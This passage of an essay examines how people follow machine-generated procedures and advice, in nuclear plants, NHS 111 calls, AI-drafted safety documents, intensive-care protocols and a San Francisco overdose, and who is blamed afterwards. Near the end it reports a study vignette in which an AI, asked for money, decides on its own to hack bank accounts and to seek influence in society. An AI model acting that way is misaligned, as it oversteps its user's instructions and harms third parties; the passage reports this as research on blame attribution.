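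The third error came from a failed sensor, which made it look as if the reactor was still producing nuclear power after the shutdown. The software offered the procedure for that emergency and the supervisor accepted it, perhaps thinking that the button led to the next step. The supervisor apparently did not notice that the screen marked the sensor's data as poor. The crew realised the mistake when they reached an instruction to add boron, which slows the nuclear reaction. The shift engineer had known all along that there was no such emergency, but did not know that the crew had switched procedures.

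The crews caught all three errors, but that does not mean crews usually catch them. The training instructor said that other crews had followed the advice to cool faster, which he considered wrong. The emergencies were also simple, chosen for people new to the system, and its developers were still correcting faults in it.

In two of the three cases, colleagues who were looking at the plant caught the error, and the supervisor, who was looking at the software's answer, did not. Operators told the researchers that they saw little point in rereading the software's detailed reasoning and would rather compare its answer with the control boards. That preference is sensible because the boards are a more independent check.

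But such a check works only if the people involved talk to each other. A supervisor using a paper procedure has to ask the operators for readings, while one using the software can work through several steps in silence. In one exercise, the operators noticed a break in a steam line and closed valves to isolate it without telling the supervisor. By the time the software checked for a break, everything looked normal, and the supervisor finished the exercise without knowing about the break.

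### Following the words or the purpose

Someone who follows a procedure *literally* does what each step says whenever its stated condition holds. Someone who follows it in an *informed* way also knows what each step is supposed to achieve and can recognise when it will not. The two may act identically in an ordinary emergency, but they differ when the situation does not match the one the writer had in mind.

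There are serious reasons to follow procedures literally. According to Roth and colleagues, crews that followed the procedures in the 1994 study by rote would eventually have reached steps that prevented severe damage to the reactor core, although the procedures were not meant to handle every fault in the best possible way. Crews that relied on their own understanding were sometimes wrong. In each scenario at least one crew, or roughly 10%, failed to identify the source of the problem, and two of the seven crews that skipped safety injection needed it.

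However, conditions would have become much worse before the procedures dealt with them, and a procedure that eventually makes the plant safe may not do so if something else fails in the meantime. Roth and colleagues conclude that operators need to understand the situation as well as follow the steps, because nobody can write a procedure for every combination of faults. They acknowledge that their results alone do not settle the question.

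The better crews checked their judgement before leaving out a step. They looked for an explanation of the reading that had triggered the step and for other signs of the fault it was meant to address. They considered what harm the step might do, and the supervisor usually consulted the rest of the crew. These checks require knowing how the plant works and why the writer included the step. They also take a few minutes, which is one reason the case for a strict duty to obey is stronger for a pilot with only seconds to avoid a collision.

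Roth and O'Hara point out that the Beznau crews had learned their procedures on paper, where they had to work through the logic themselves. The researchers wondered whether operators who had only ever used the software would understand the procedures well enough to notice when the software was wrong. An employer that expects operators to understand the procedures they follow, but trains them only to click through the steps, is relying on an ability it has not given them.

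### Language models that write or select procedures

*Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors* (2026) reports that only one commercial nuclear plant in the United States uses digital procedures. Ulrich, Folk and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory converted three paper procedures to digital form for a test facility for very small reactors. They found that a change to the software's logic can alter what operators do even if the words on the screen stay almost the same. A reviewer who compares the old and new text may therefore approve a procedure without noticing that it now branches differently. The researchers recommend a fixed printout that shows changes to the logic as well as the wording.

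This matters more if a language model does the conversion, as in Kim, Ulrich and colleagues' *Structured Digitization of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Procedures Using Large Language Models* (2026). A missing sentence is fairly easy to spot, but a slight error in converting a condition could go unnoticed until operators rely on that condition in an emergency.

A more cautious design restricts the model to existing procedures. In *SOPRAG* (2026), software finds the procedure that best matches an operator's question, and the model must then follow that procedure's verified sequence of steps. This makes invented steps less likely, but it does not help an operator who receives the wrong procedure.

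Other systems write new steps. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a test rig that imitates a reactor. The assistant compared 31 measurements and correctly explained that the rig was producing no power because the control rods were fully inserted. It also wrote instructions for moving the rods in steps of 5%, with a 30-second pause after each. This example shows that the model can write a sensible procedure, but it gives little idea of how often the model would write a bad one.

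The error rate for a whole procedure can be much higher than the rate for a single step, as *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out about industrial documents. If each step has probability *p* of being right and errors are independent, all *n* steps are right with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 steps that are each right 98% of the time, this is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, so about 45% of procedures contain at least one error. In practice errors probably cluster, so more procedures would be free of errors and some would contain several. A deployer should therefore measure how many complete procedures are right, as well as how many steps.

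A language model can also give different answers to the same request. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists this variability among the obstacles to using language models in the nuclear industry. Testing one procedure written by a model therefore gives limited assurance about the next. A plant can avoid this problem by approving one text and reusing it, but then it loses the advantage of steps written for the emergency at hand.

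Tests of a model's knowledge are also not enough. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) measures models against the exam for American reactor operators, but a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend an action the operator is not allowed to take. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests for this problem by checking whether a proposed action rests on valid evidence, follows the plant's procedures, stays within the operator's authority and has acceptable physical consequences. A good score on one criterion does not make up for failing another. The first version covers only two plant profiles and does not establish that any model is ready for use.

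### Scripts for health calls

NHS Pathways is the software behind NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent health problems, and some ambulance services also use it for emergency calls. Most of the people who answer the phone are not clinicians. The software shows them a question, they enter the caller's answer, and the answer determines the next question. Early questions are about signs of immediate danger. The call ends with an outcome such as sending an ambulance, arranging an appointment with a doctor or giving advice on care at home.

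A control-room system reads sensors, but this software depends entirely on what the caller says and how the handler interprets it. If a parent says that a child is "not really himself", the handler has to decide which of the available answers fits. The handler can rephrase a question that the caller doesn't understand, ask for more detail and bring in a clinician, but is not supposed to diagnose the patient or replace the software's outcome with a less urgent one.

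William Mead, a one-year-old boy in Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014 after a chest infection. His mother had called NHS 111 the day before, but the call did not lead to the urgent treatment he needed. NHS England's investigation, published in January 2016, found that the software was not sensitive enough to the warning signs of sepsis. It also suggested that a clinician who heard the boy crying on the line would probably have recognised a child in distress.

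The investigators did not blame the call handler alone. Doctors had failed to recognise how ill William was in the weeks before his death, and a doctor who spoke to the family out of hours could not see his medical records. The report recommended training the helpline's handlers to recognise complex calls, ask further questions and involve a clinician sooner.

That recommendation is sensible but has a limit. A reactor operator knows what a step is for and can therefore tell when it does not fit, but a handler without clinical training may be unable to tell that the software has left out an important question. The handler can still notice that a parent sounds frightened or that the answers do not fit the options. It is therefore fair to expect the handler to pass such a call to a clinician, provided that one is available and the employer does not penalise long calls. Recognising sepsis from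 the answers is mainly the job of the people who design the questions.

### Safety procedures drafted by AI

Factories, building sites and warehouses have safety procedures too, and employers increasingly use AI to draft them. A common example is a lockout procedure, which tells workers how to cut off a machine's power and stop anyone from restarting it during repairs. If the draft leaves out a second power source, a worker can follow every step and still be injured.

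TRADESAFE, an American seller of lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in September 2026. Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* that 399 of them knew something about how their employer produced safety documents. Of these, 51% said their organisation used generative AI to help write them. Only 49% of respondents said someone independently reviewed the AI's output before use.

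The answers about review depended heavily on the person's job:

| Role | Said that someone independently reviews AI drafts |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

TRADESAFE's vice president, Herbert Post, suggested that leaders may believe there is a check that workers do not see. That could explain the low figure for frontline workers, since only 31% of them knew how their employer produced the documents, compared with 76% of leaders. It does not explain the safety professionals' answers well, because they would often do the check themselves. Leaders may be describing official policy while safety staff describe what actually happens, or the groups may work for different kinds of companies.

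More than a third of respondents (36%) said they had seen AI-written safety documents that were out of date, too vague or missing a step. One in five reported a bad outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss, and 3% reported a serious injury. These are workers' own accounts, and nobody seems to have checked whether the AI caused the error or whether documents written by people were any better. The level of use is also uncertain. HSM's *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts* (2026) describes a survey of British health and safety professionals by the training firm Astutis, in which only one in ten said they actively used AI. That survey asked about people's own use, so both results can be right.

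TRADESAFE also tested whom people would blame. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake, and the survey randomly varied whether a person had written it, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it without any review. The shares who blamed either company leadership or the safety department for a serious injury were:

- 56% for the unreviewed AI draft (28% for each of the two)
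- 49% for the procedure written by a person
- 39% for the reviewed AI draft

If the three groups were about the same size, the gap between 56% and 49% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between 56% and 39% probably is not. People seem to blame an organisation less if it arranged a review, even when the review missed the mistake. This gives employers a reason to have a reviewer sign every document, whether or not the reviewer has time to find mistakes.

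In the case without a review, only 9% blamed "the employee who handled the document". That phrase suggests someone who prepared the document or passed it on, and who may never go near the machine. Respondents were not asked about a worker who carried out the faulty procedure, so the low figure is not evidence of sympathy for such a worker. It also doesn't show how many people would blame them, particularly if the mistake injured someone else.

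## Machine-generated orders and advice in hospitals

Unlike most helpline call handlers, nurses and doctors are trained to judge many of the steps a computer gives them. In hospitals these steps come from *clinical decision support*, software that gives health workers patient-specific advice, alerts or orders. The best evidence that staff should usually follow its recommendations comes from intensive care.

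### Protocols that compute the next step

In 1985 Alan Morris and his colleagues at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City began writing computer rules for adjusting mechanical ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients. The rules were detailed enough for a computer to work out the exact next change from the latest readings, whereas an ordinary guideline might give a doctor a target range for blood oxygen and leave the method open.

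*The evolution of eProtocols that enable reproducible clinical research and care methods* (Blagev, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version for insulin. The nurse enters the patient's blood glucose, the current insulin rate and whether the patient is receiving glucose. The screen shows a new rate, and a timer counts down to the next measurement. The nurse can accept or decline the recommendation, and a nurse who declines picks a reason from a menu or types one. The developers study these reasons and revise the rules.

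Many of the rules have not been tested in trials. For example, nobody has tested whether it is better to wait one hour or two before measuring again after a particular rise in glucose, so the developers argued until they agreed on something reasonable. They defend following such rules because a hospital cannot find out which treatment works best if every clinician does something slightly different. Morris, in *2023 MCBK global meeting*, calls much of this variation "mindless". The developers' argument is a good reason for consistency in general, but a weak reason to obey an instruction that looks wrong for a particular patient, so it matters that staff can decline.

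Clinicians usually follow insulin doses recommended by a computer program. Morris, Orme and Truwit (2008), in *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, found that clinicians in four intensive care units followed between 91% and 98% of the instructions. *Glucose control in intensive care* reports a similar figure for a different program in Zurich and Graz, where staff followed 98.2% of 3,285 recommended doses. Of the 59 doses they changed, they lowered 54, sometimes because they felt uneasy about the amount. Lowering the dose is the cautious choice because too much insulin can quickly cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose.

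High acceptance could mean that the instructions were good or that nobody was checking them, so patient outcomes matter more. Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, randomly assigned 1,550 patients in Belgium and the Netherlands to insulin dosing by software or by the nurses' own judgement. The typical patient's glucose was in the target range 67.0% of the time with the software and 47.1% without it. Severe low glucose was about equally rare in both groups, and infections, length of stay and deaths did not differ, so the better glucose control had no visible benefit for patients' health. The software also made nurses measure glucose every 2.3 hours instead of every 3.0, which probably explains part of the improvement. The advantage was smallest in Leuven, whose own practice the developers had used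 as their model.

The results for ventilators are better. According to Blagev and colleagues, Morris's protocol shortened the time needed to wean patients off the machine in a trial at several hospitals. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reports a more recent trial with 248 children whose lungs had failed. Weaning took a median of 0.09 days (about two hours) when software recommended the settings, compared with 1.04 days under usual care. The children in the software group also seemed less debilitated when they left intensive care, though the two groups' breathing muscles were about equally strong by the time they went home.

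Departing from a protocol can be dangerous too. In *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm*, most episodes of low glucose came after staff had failed to follow the algorithm. The departures may not have caused these episodes, because staff may depart from the algorithm more often when a patient is unstable. The algorithm also required nurses to do calculations they often had no time for. Software removes this problem by doing the calculations for them.

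Following a protocol faithfully helps patients only if its target is right. The insulin protocol at LDS Hospital originally had a blood glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL because an early trial had found that such tight control saved lives. NICE-SUGAR, a later trial at many hospitals, found that more patients died under tight control, and the developers then let hospitals choose other targets. A nurse who carried out every instruction could not have noticed the problem, because a small rise in the death rate is visible only across thousands of patients. Responsibility for the target therefore lies with the people who chose it and with those whose job is to keep up with new trials.

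### The overdose in San Francisco

Staff usually have a chance to correct a wrong insulin rate, because the next glucose reading is due within a few hours, but they have no such chance with a single huge dose of a drug.

In 2013 the University of California, San Francisco gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, about 38 times the intended dose of the antibiotic Septra. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the university, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* quotes him as saying that the doctor who entered the order began a process that "never could have happened in the age of paper".

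The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and the hospital required doctors to order doses by weight for children that light. At 5 mg per kilogram the dose came to 193 mg, but a tablet contained 160 mg, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to change the order to one tablet. She typed 160 without noticing that the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets

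The software warned her of an overdose. She had just settled the dose with the pharmacist and was used to pointless warnings, so she dismissed it. The pharmacist, who had asked for the correction and expected to see it, also dismissed a warning and approved the order.

The order then went to a packing robot, which put 38½ tablets on plastic rings. In an interview quoted on the blog Rough Type, the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, told Wachter that technicians only sorted the robot's packages by location and put them in a bin. The hospital had eliminated an intermediate step in the pharmacy.

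According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought 39 tablets seemed like a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. When she scanned the barcode on the first packet, the computer showed that 39 tablets was the intended dose. Wondering whether the boy was in a research programme, she gave him all of them. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

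The doctor relied on the agreement with the pharmacist, and the pharmacist relied on his own request. The robot filled the approved order, and the nurse relied on the scan. But the scan could only show that the tablets matched the order. It would have shown a match for any dose that someone had entered and approved, so it was not evidence that 39 tablets was the right dose.

The overdose warnings were the only automated check that used outside information, because they compared the order with a normal dose for the drug. They were right, but they came in a form that staff had learned to ignore. Levitt believed the barcode, which had no outside information about the dose. A hospital that wants staff to respond sensibly to its machines has to make clear what each one has checked.

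Levitt noticed the problem, but she had no one free to talk to and no reason to trust her doubt over the computer's answer. It is fair to say that she should have rung the pharmacy to ask why the dose was so high, but harder to say that she was more at fault than the people who knew how the dose had come about. Longreads quotes Wachter's view that competent people trying to do the right thing cause most errors, and that strengthening the system usually does more good than trying to rid it of human error. In this case, the software could have refused an order for dozens of times the normal dose until someone typed a reason.

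### Warnings and double checks

Staff who dismiss warnings are often right to do so, which makes the habit hard to break. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes software that looked for patients who might have a severe form of lung failure but did not seem to be getting the recommended gentle ventilation. It found 455 such episodes and sent 2,876 messages about them, more than six per episode. The designers estimated they avoided another 1,812 by excluding patients already getting the right treatment.

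Staff followed 48% of the recommendations in these messages. The rate was 65% for changes to the settings of patients already on a computerised ventilation protocol, but only 14% for recommendations to start using the protocol. The software detected only possible lung failure, so some refusals were probably correct. The difference also limits what the acceptance rates for insulin show, because they came from patients whose clinicians had already agreed to use the protocol. The same clinicians might have ignored a recommendation to start it.

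Many hospitals require a second nurse to check dangerous drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Usually the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A hospital that counted signatures would therefore overestimate the benefit of double-checking, perhaps by more than the formulas for dependence between two checkers suggest.

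Double checks can fail even when nurses discuss the detail that is wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* found 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without recognising the error. In the other 15, the check did not cover that step. Resuscitation is unusually stressful, but *Opioid Room of Horrors* found a similar weakness in a calmer exercise, where participants typically performed just one of the seven items in a double check and fewer than half checked the dose.

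Some evidence favors double checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of missed doses, though it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks are better than one. A second person can plausibly notice a missed dose, because an empty entry in the chart is easy to see. The second nurse can catch a wrong dose only by working out the dose from the original order before looking at the first nurse's answer. Even that would not have helped in Garcia's case, because the original order was wrong.

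### From marked mammograms to wrong diagnoses

The older experiments on medical advice mostly concerned mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Readers without the software detected 46% of the cancers it had failed to mark, while readers with it detected 21%. These misses were omission errors, since readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that there was nothing to find.

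Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested commission errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews the study, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms were, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that readers rated correctly was:

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
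|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion. These figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the radiologists never rated the same images without advice. The gap between the columns combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice.

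Language models have made it possible to give such advice about almost any patient. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of the doctors received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

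Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

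These averages understate the effect of an individual error, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss was about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the recommendations. If the errors did not affect the other doctors, those who consulted the recommendations lost about 40 points per flawed case (28 ÷ 0.7). The trial had no group working without AI, so these losses, too, are relative to good advice rather than no advice.

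The doctors' training did not prevent these errors, and it did not show them which of the six answers to doubt. Skitka's students had also made errors despite being told that their aid could fail.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave doctors that information. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained significant errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a traffic light for each case that combined ratings from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The design resembles the confidence display that helped pilots in the icing study,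 but its warning comes from other models, which are less likely to share a mistake than a model that rates itself. If they do share the mistake, the light is green even though the diagnosis is wrong.

Distrust alone may not stop people from following bad advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that people may accept a recommendation because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. Specialists can behave differently. The same paper describes a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly kept to their own view when given AI advice.

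### Weighing wrong advice against right advice

Early trials gave little evidence that language models helped doctors much. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning when doctors could use GPT-4, although the model did well on its own. Later results are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial, published the same year, in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

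The most useful evidence comes from studies that record a doctor's answer before and after the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 exam-style questions each. The doctors then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their own. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

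In the published counts, CORA was right on 644 of the 736 occasions. On these, the doctors corrected 110 errors but dropped six right answers that CORA shared, a net gain of 104 correct answers, or about 16 per 100 occasions. On the 92 occasions when CORA was wrong, correct answers fell by 17, or about 18 per 100. At these rates, the gains and losses would balance if CORA were right about 18 ÷ (16 + 18) = 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the pilots' icing display.

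The doctors resisted wrong advice much better than the pilots did. The calculation has the same limits as the one for the pilots. The doctors also knew they were in a study about whether sources support an answer, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a shift.

The sources had a mixed effect. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor adopted CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But when the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support for CORA's answer and in only 8 of 23 cases with it. Chanda and colleagues plausibly treat this as a safety risk of adding sources, but doctors who had already started to believe an answer may also have judged its sources more generously. Either way, a link to a real guideline offers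 little protection if the reader misjudges whether the guideline supports the advice.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found an even better ratio of corrections to new errors. Clinicians diagnosed images before and after seeing an AI system's answer. Seeing the answer led to 384 corrections and 46 new errors in 1,300 assessments. The clinician had initially disagreed with the AI's main diagnosis in only 13 of the 46 new errors, so simple deference does not explain most of them.

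Treatment is harder to score than a diagnosis with one correct answer, because it may involve a dozen separate actions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor worked on some cases with GPT-5.4 and on others without AI. Doctors wrote better plans with the model, but they often left out appropriate actions it suggested, and their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. If the doctors had added everything the model suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the model's own.

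It is not safe to copy an AI system's plan without further review. When Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on their own, the systems' plans could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, which are harder for a doctor to notice than a wrong drug on the screen. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems, so refusing to use AI is not automatically the cautious choice.

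### The clinician's double bind

Doctors can expect criticism for not using independent judgement if they follow bad advice, and for ignoring the system if they reject good advice. The two situations may look the same when doctors have to decide, because they know only that the system's advice differs from their own judgement.

On 219 occasions in the dermatology study, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right on 171 of these and the doctor on 48. After seeing CORA's advice, the doctors gave the correct answer on 141, fewer than the 171 they would have got right by always deferring to CORA. On 75 of these occasions, the doctors judged that no source supported CORA. CORA was right on 50 of them, so even there the doctors would have been right more often by deferring than by keeping their own answer.

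A hospital that looked only at these totals would tell its doctors to defer. The doctors would then give up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in all 48 cases where they had been right and the system wrong. In the ear study, clinicians who rejected the AI's advice made a correct final diagnosis only 31.7% of the time, so even a careful clinician who overrules such a system will usually be wrong. But both studies used questions or images that contained all the information the system needed. A doctor who has examined the patient may have information that the system lacks, and that is a much better reason to reject its advice than confidence alone.

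Telling doctors to trust themselves more is therefore poor advice in general. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and the tendency is strongest in highly trained experts. Telling doctors to trust the machine more would worsen the errors that Qazi and colleagues observed. Doctors need a way to tell when to rely on the machine and when to rely on their own judgment, and the traffic light is one of the few remedies meant to provide it.

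Records make the doctor's dilemma worse. When a doctor missed a diagnosis in the past, there was often nothing to show that the right answer had been available. A hospital's software can now store the recommendation, when the doctor saw it and that the doctor rejected it. After a bad outcome, that record makes the rejection look worse than it may have been, because it leaves out the wrong recommendations the doctor sensibly rejected that month. Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect doctors to review every output and take responsibility for it.

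Fear of blame can also shape the advice itself. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, in which some patients could consult a chatbot before seeing the doctor. The chatbot steered patients away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, which matched its developers' concerns about liability. The doctors' decisions shifted the same way, although they had not asked for the advice and may not have known that it came from a machine. Ordering another test is also the easiest choice for a doctor who fears being wrong either way, though the patient bears some of its cost.

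Hospitals can ease this problem by deciding beforehand whether each system gives orders or advice. If an insulin protocol has a long record of testing, staff can reasonably follow its instructions unless they have a specific reason not to, and the hospital should be responsible for the result when they follow them. If a language model suggests a diagnosis, the doctor should be responsible for having considered it and for the reasons given, even if the model later proves right. The menu of reasons in Morris's protocols is a good model for recording such decisions because the developers used the answers to correct the rules. If a hospital used the menu to find staff to discipline, nurses would soon learn to accept instructions they doubted.

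## Who gets blamed, and who deserves it

Researchers can use a survey to learn whom people blame for an accident, but not to settle who deserves the blame. A nurse may take most of the blame for an overdose because she gave the injection, even if no nurse could have known the dose was wrong. People can also be too lenient, for example towards an employer whose reviewer signed a faulty safety document without having time to read it.

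### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea from well-known accidents and the news coverage of them.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

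In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

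Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot if it works within set limits and gives the pilot enough time to take over outside them. So an autopilot that hands over a confusing emergency is by definition working correctly, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls.

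These cases show that a moral crumple zone can form, but not how often one does. Elish picked famous accidents and quoted headlines without counting them. She also accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, so some of the blame was fair. Neither crew was carrying out a wrong instruction from a machine. The operators at Three Mile Island overrode automatic pumps that were working correctly.

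Elish's counterexample is the case closest to an executor's situation. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. It could deliver a dose and then display an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician would give another. Technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. An executor who acts on a machine's false message may therefore escape blame if the cause is known before the accident becomes public. When the Meta incident first became public, the company's spokesperson was already saying that the engineer could have done other checks.

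### Drivers and automated cars

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

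*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people generally judge such crashes this way. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to intervene. They then rated each one's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The machine's rating was for either the car or the company that made it.

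In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the other driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver that made the mistake more than the other, by about 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. It made almost no difference whether that driver was the person or the machine. This contradicts any general claim that the nearest human takes most of the blame.

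In other stories both drivers made a mistake, the main one by heading for the pedestrian and the other by failing to step in. The person scored about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies and roughly 3 to 11 points higher in three further studies, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the story or the participants.

Participants also blamed the car less for the fatal mistake when a person was involved. A fully automated car received 75.6 points of blame, compared with 59.5 when a person was supposed to be monitoring it and 48.5 when the person was driving and the machine was monitoring. This supports Elish's idea that people shield the technology they work with from blame. But having the last chance to prevent the crash hardly affected blame, and in one study it lowered a driver's score by about 7 points. Participants seem to have blamed the person more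 for being human than for being nearest to the harm.

People can also assign some of the blame to a machine that only gives warnings. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) had 746 people read about a driver with an AI assistant that communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been switched off, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the active assistant's.

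When the driver avoided a crash, participants gave the active assistant about as much credit as the driver. The assistant's score was 86 points higher for a good outcome than for a bad one, while the driver's score barely changed. A company that sells such an assistant can therefore expect a larger share of the praise than of the blame.

In a second study, 194 people read the same crash story with a device that did not use AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI assistant but not with an ordinary tool. The ordinary device's rating did not rise when it was active, which fits this conclusion. The evidence from the driver's rating is less clear. It fell by 17 points with the ordinary device, compared with 28 with AI, so part of the leniency toward the driver may come from having had any kind of help.

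### When the person and the AI swap roles

The driving studies left out the case in which a machine tells a person to do something harmful. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, included it by writing the same crime in several versions. In the basic version a man asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. In another he tells it to hack them. The researchers then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the man did the hacking. Average blame, again from 0 to 100, was as follows:

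| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the man |
|---|---|---|
| He tells the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| He asks the AI for money and it decides to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI tells him to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks him for money and he decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

In the second row, participants blamed the AI more than they blamed the only person in the story, which is another exception to the crumple zone. Making the AI more independent had no further effect. When it also chose the goal in order to gain influence in society, participants gave it an average blame rating of 73.

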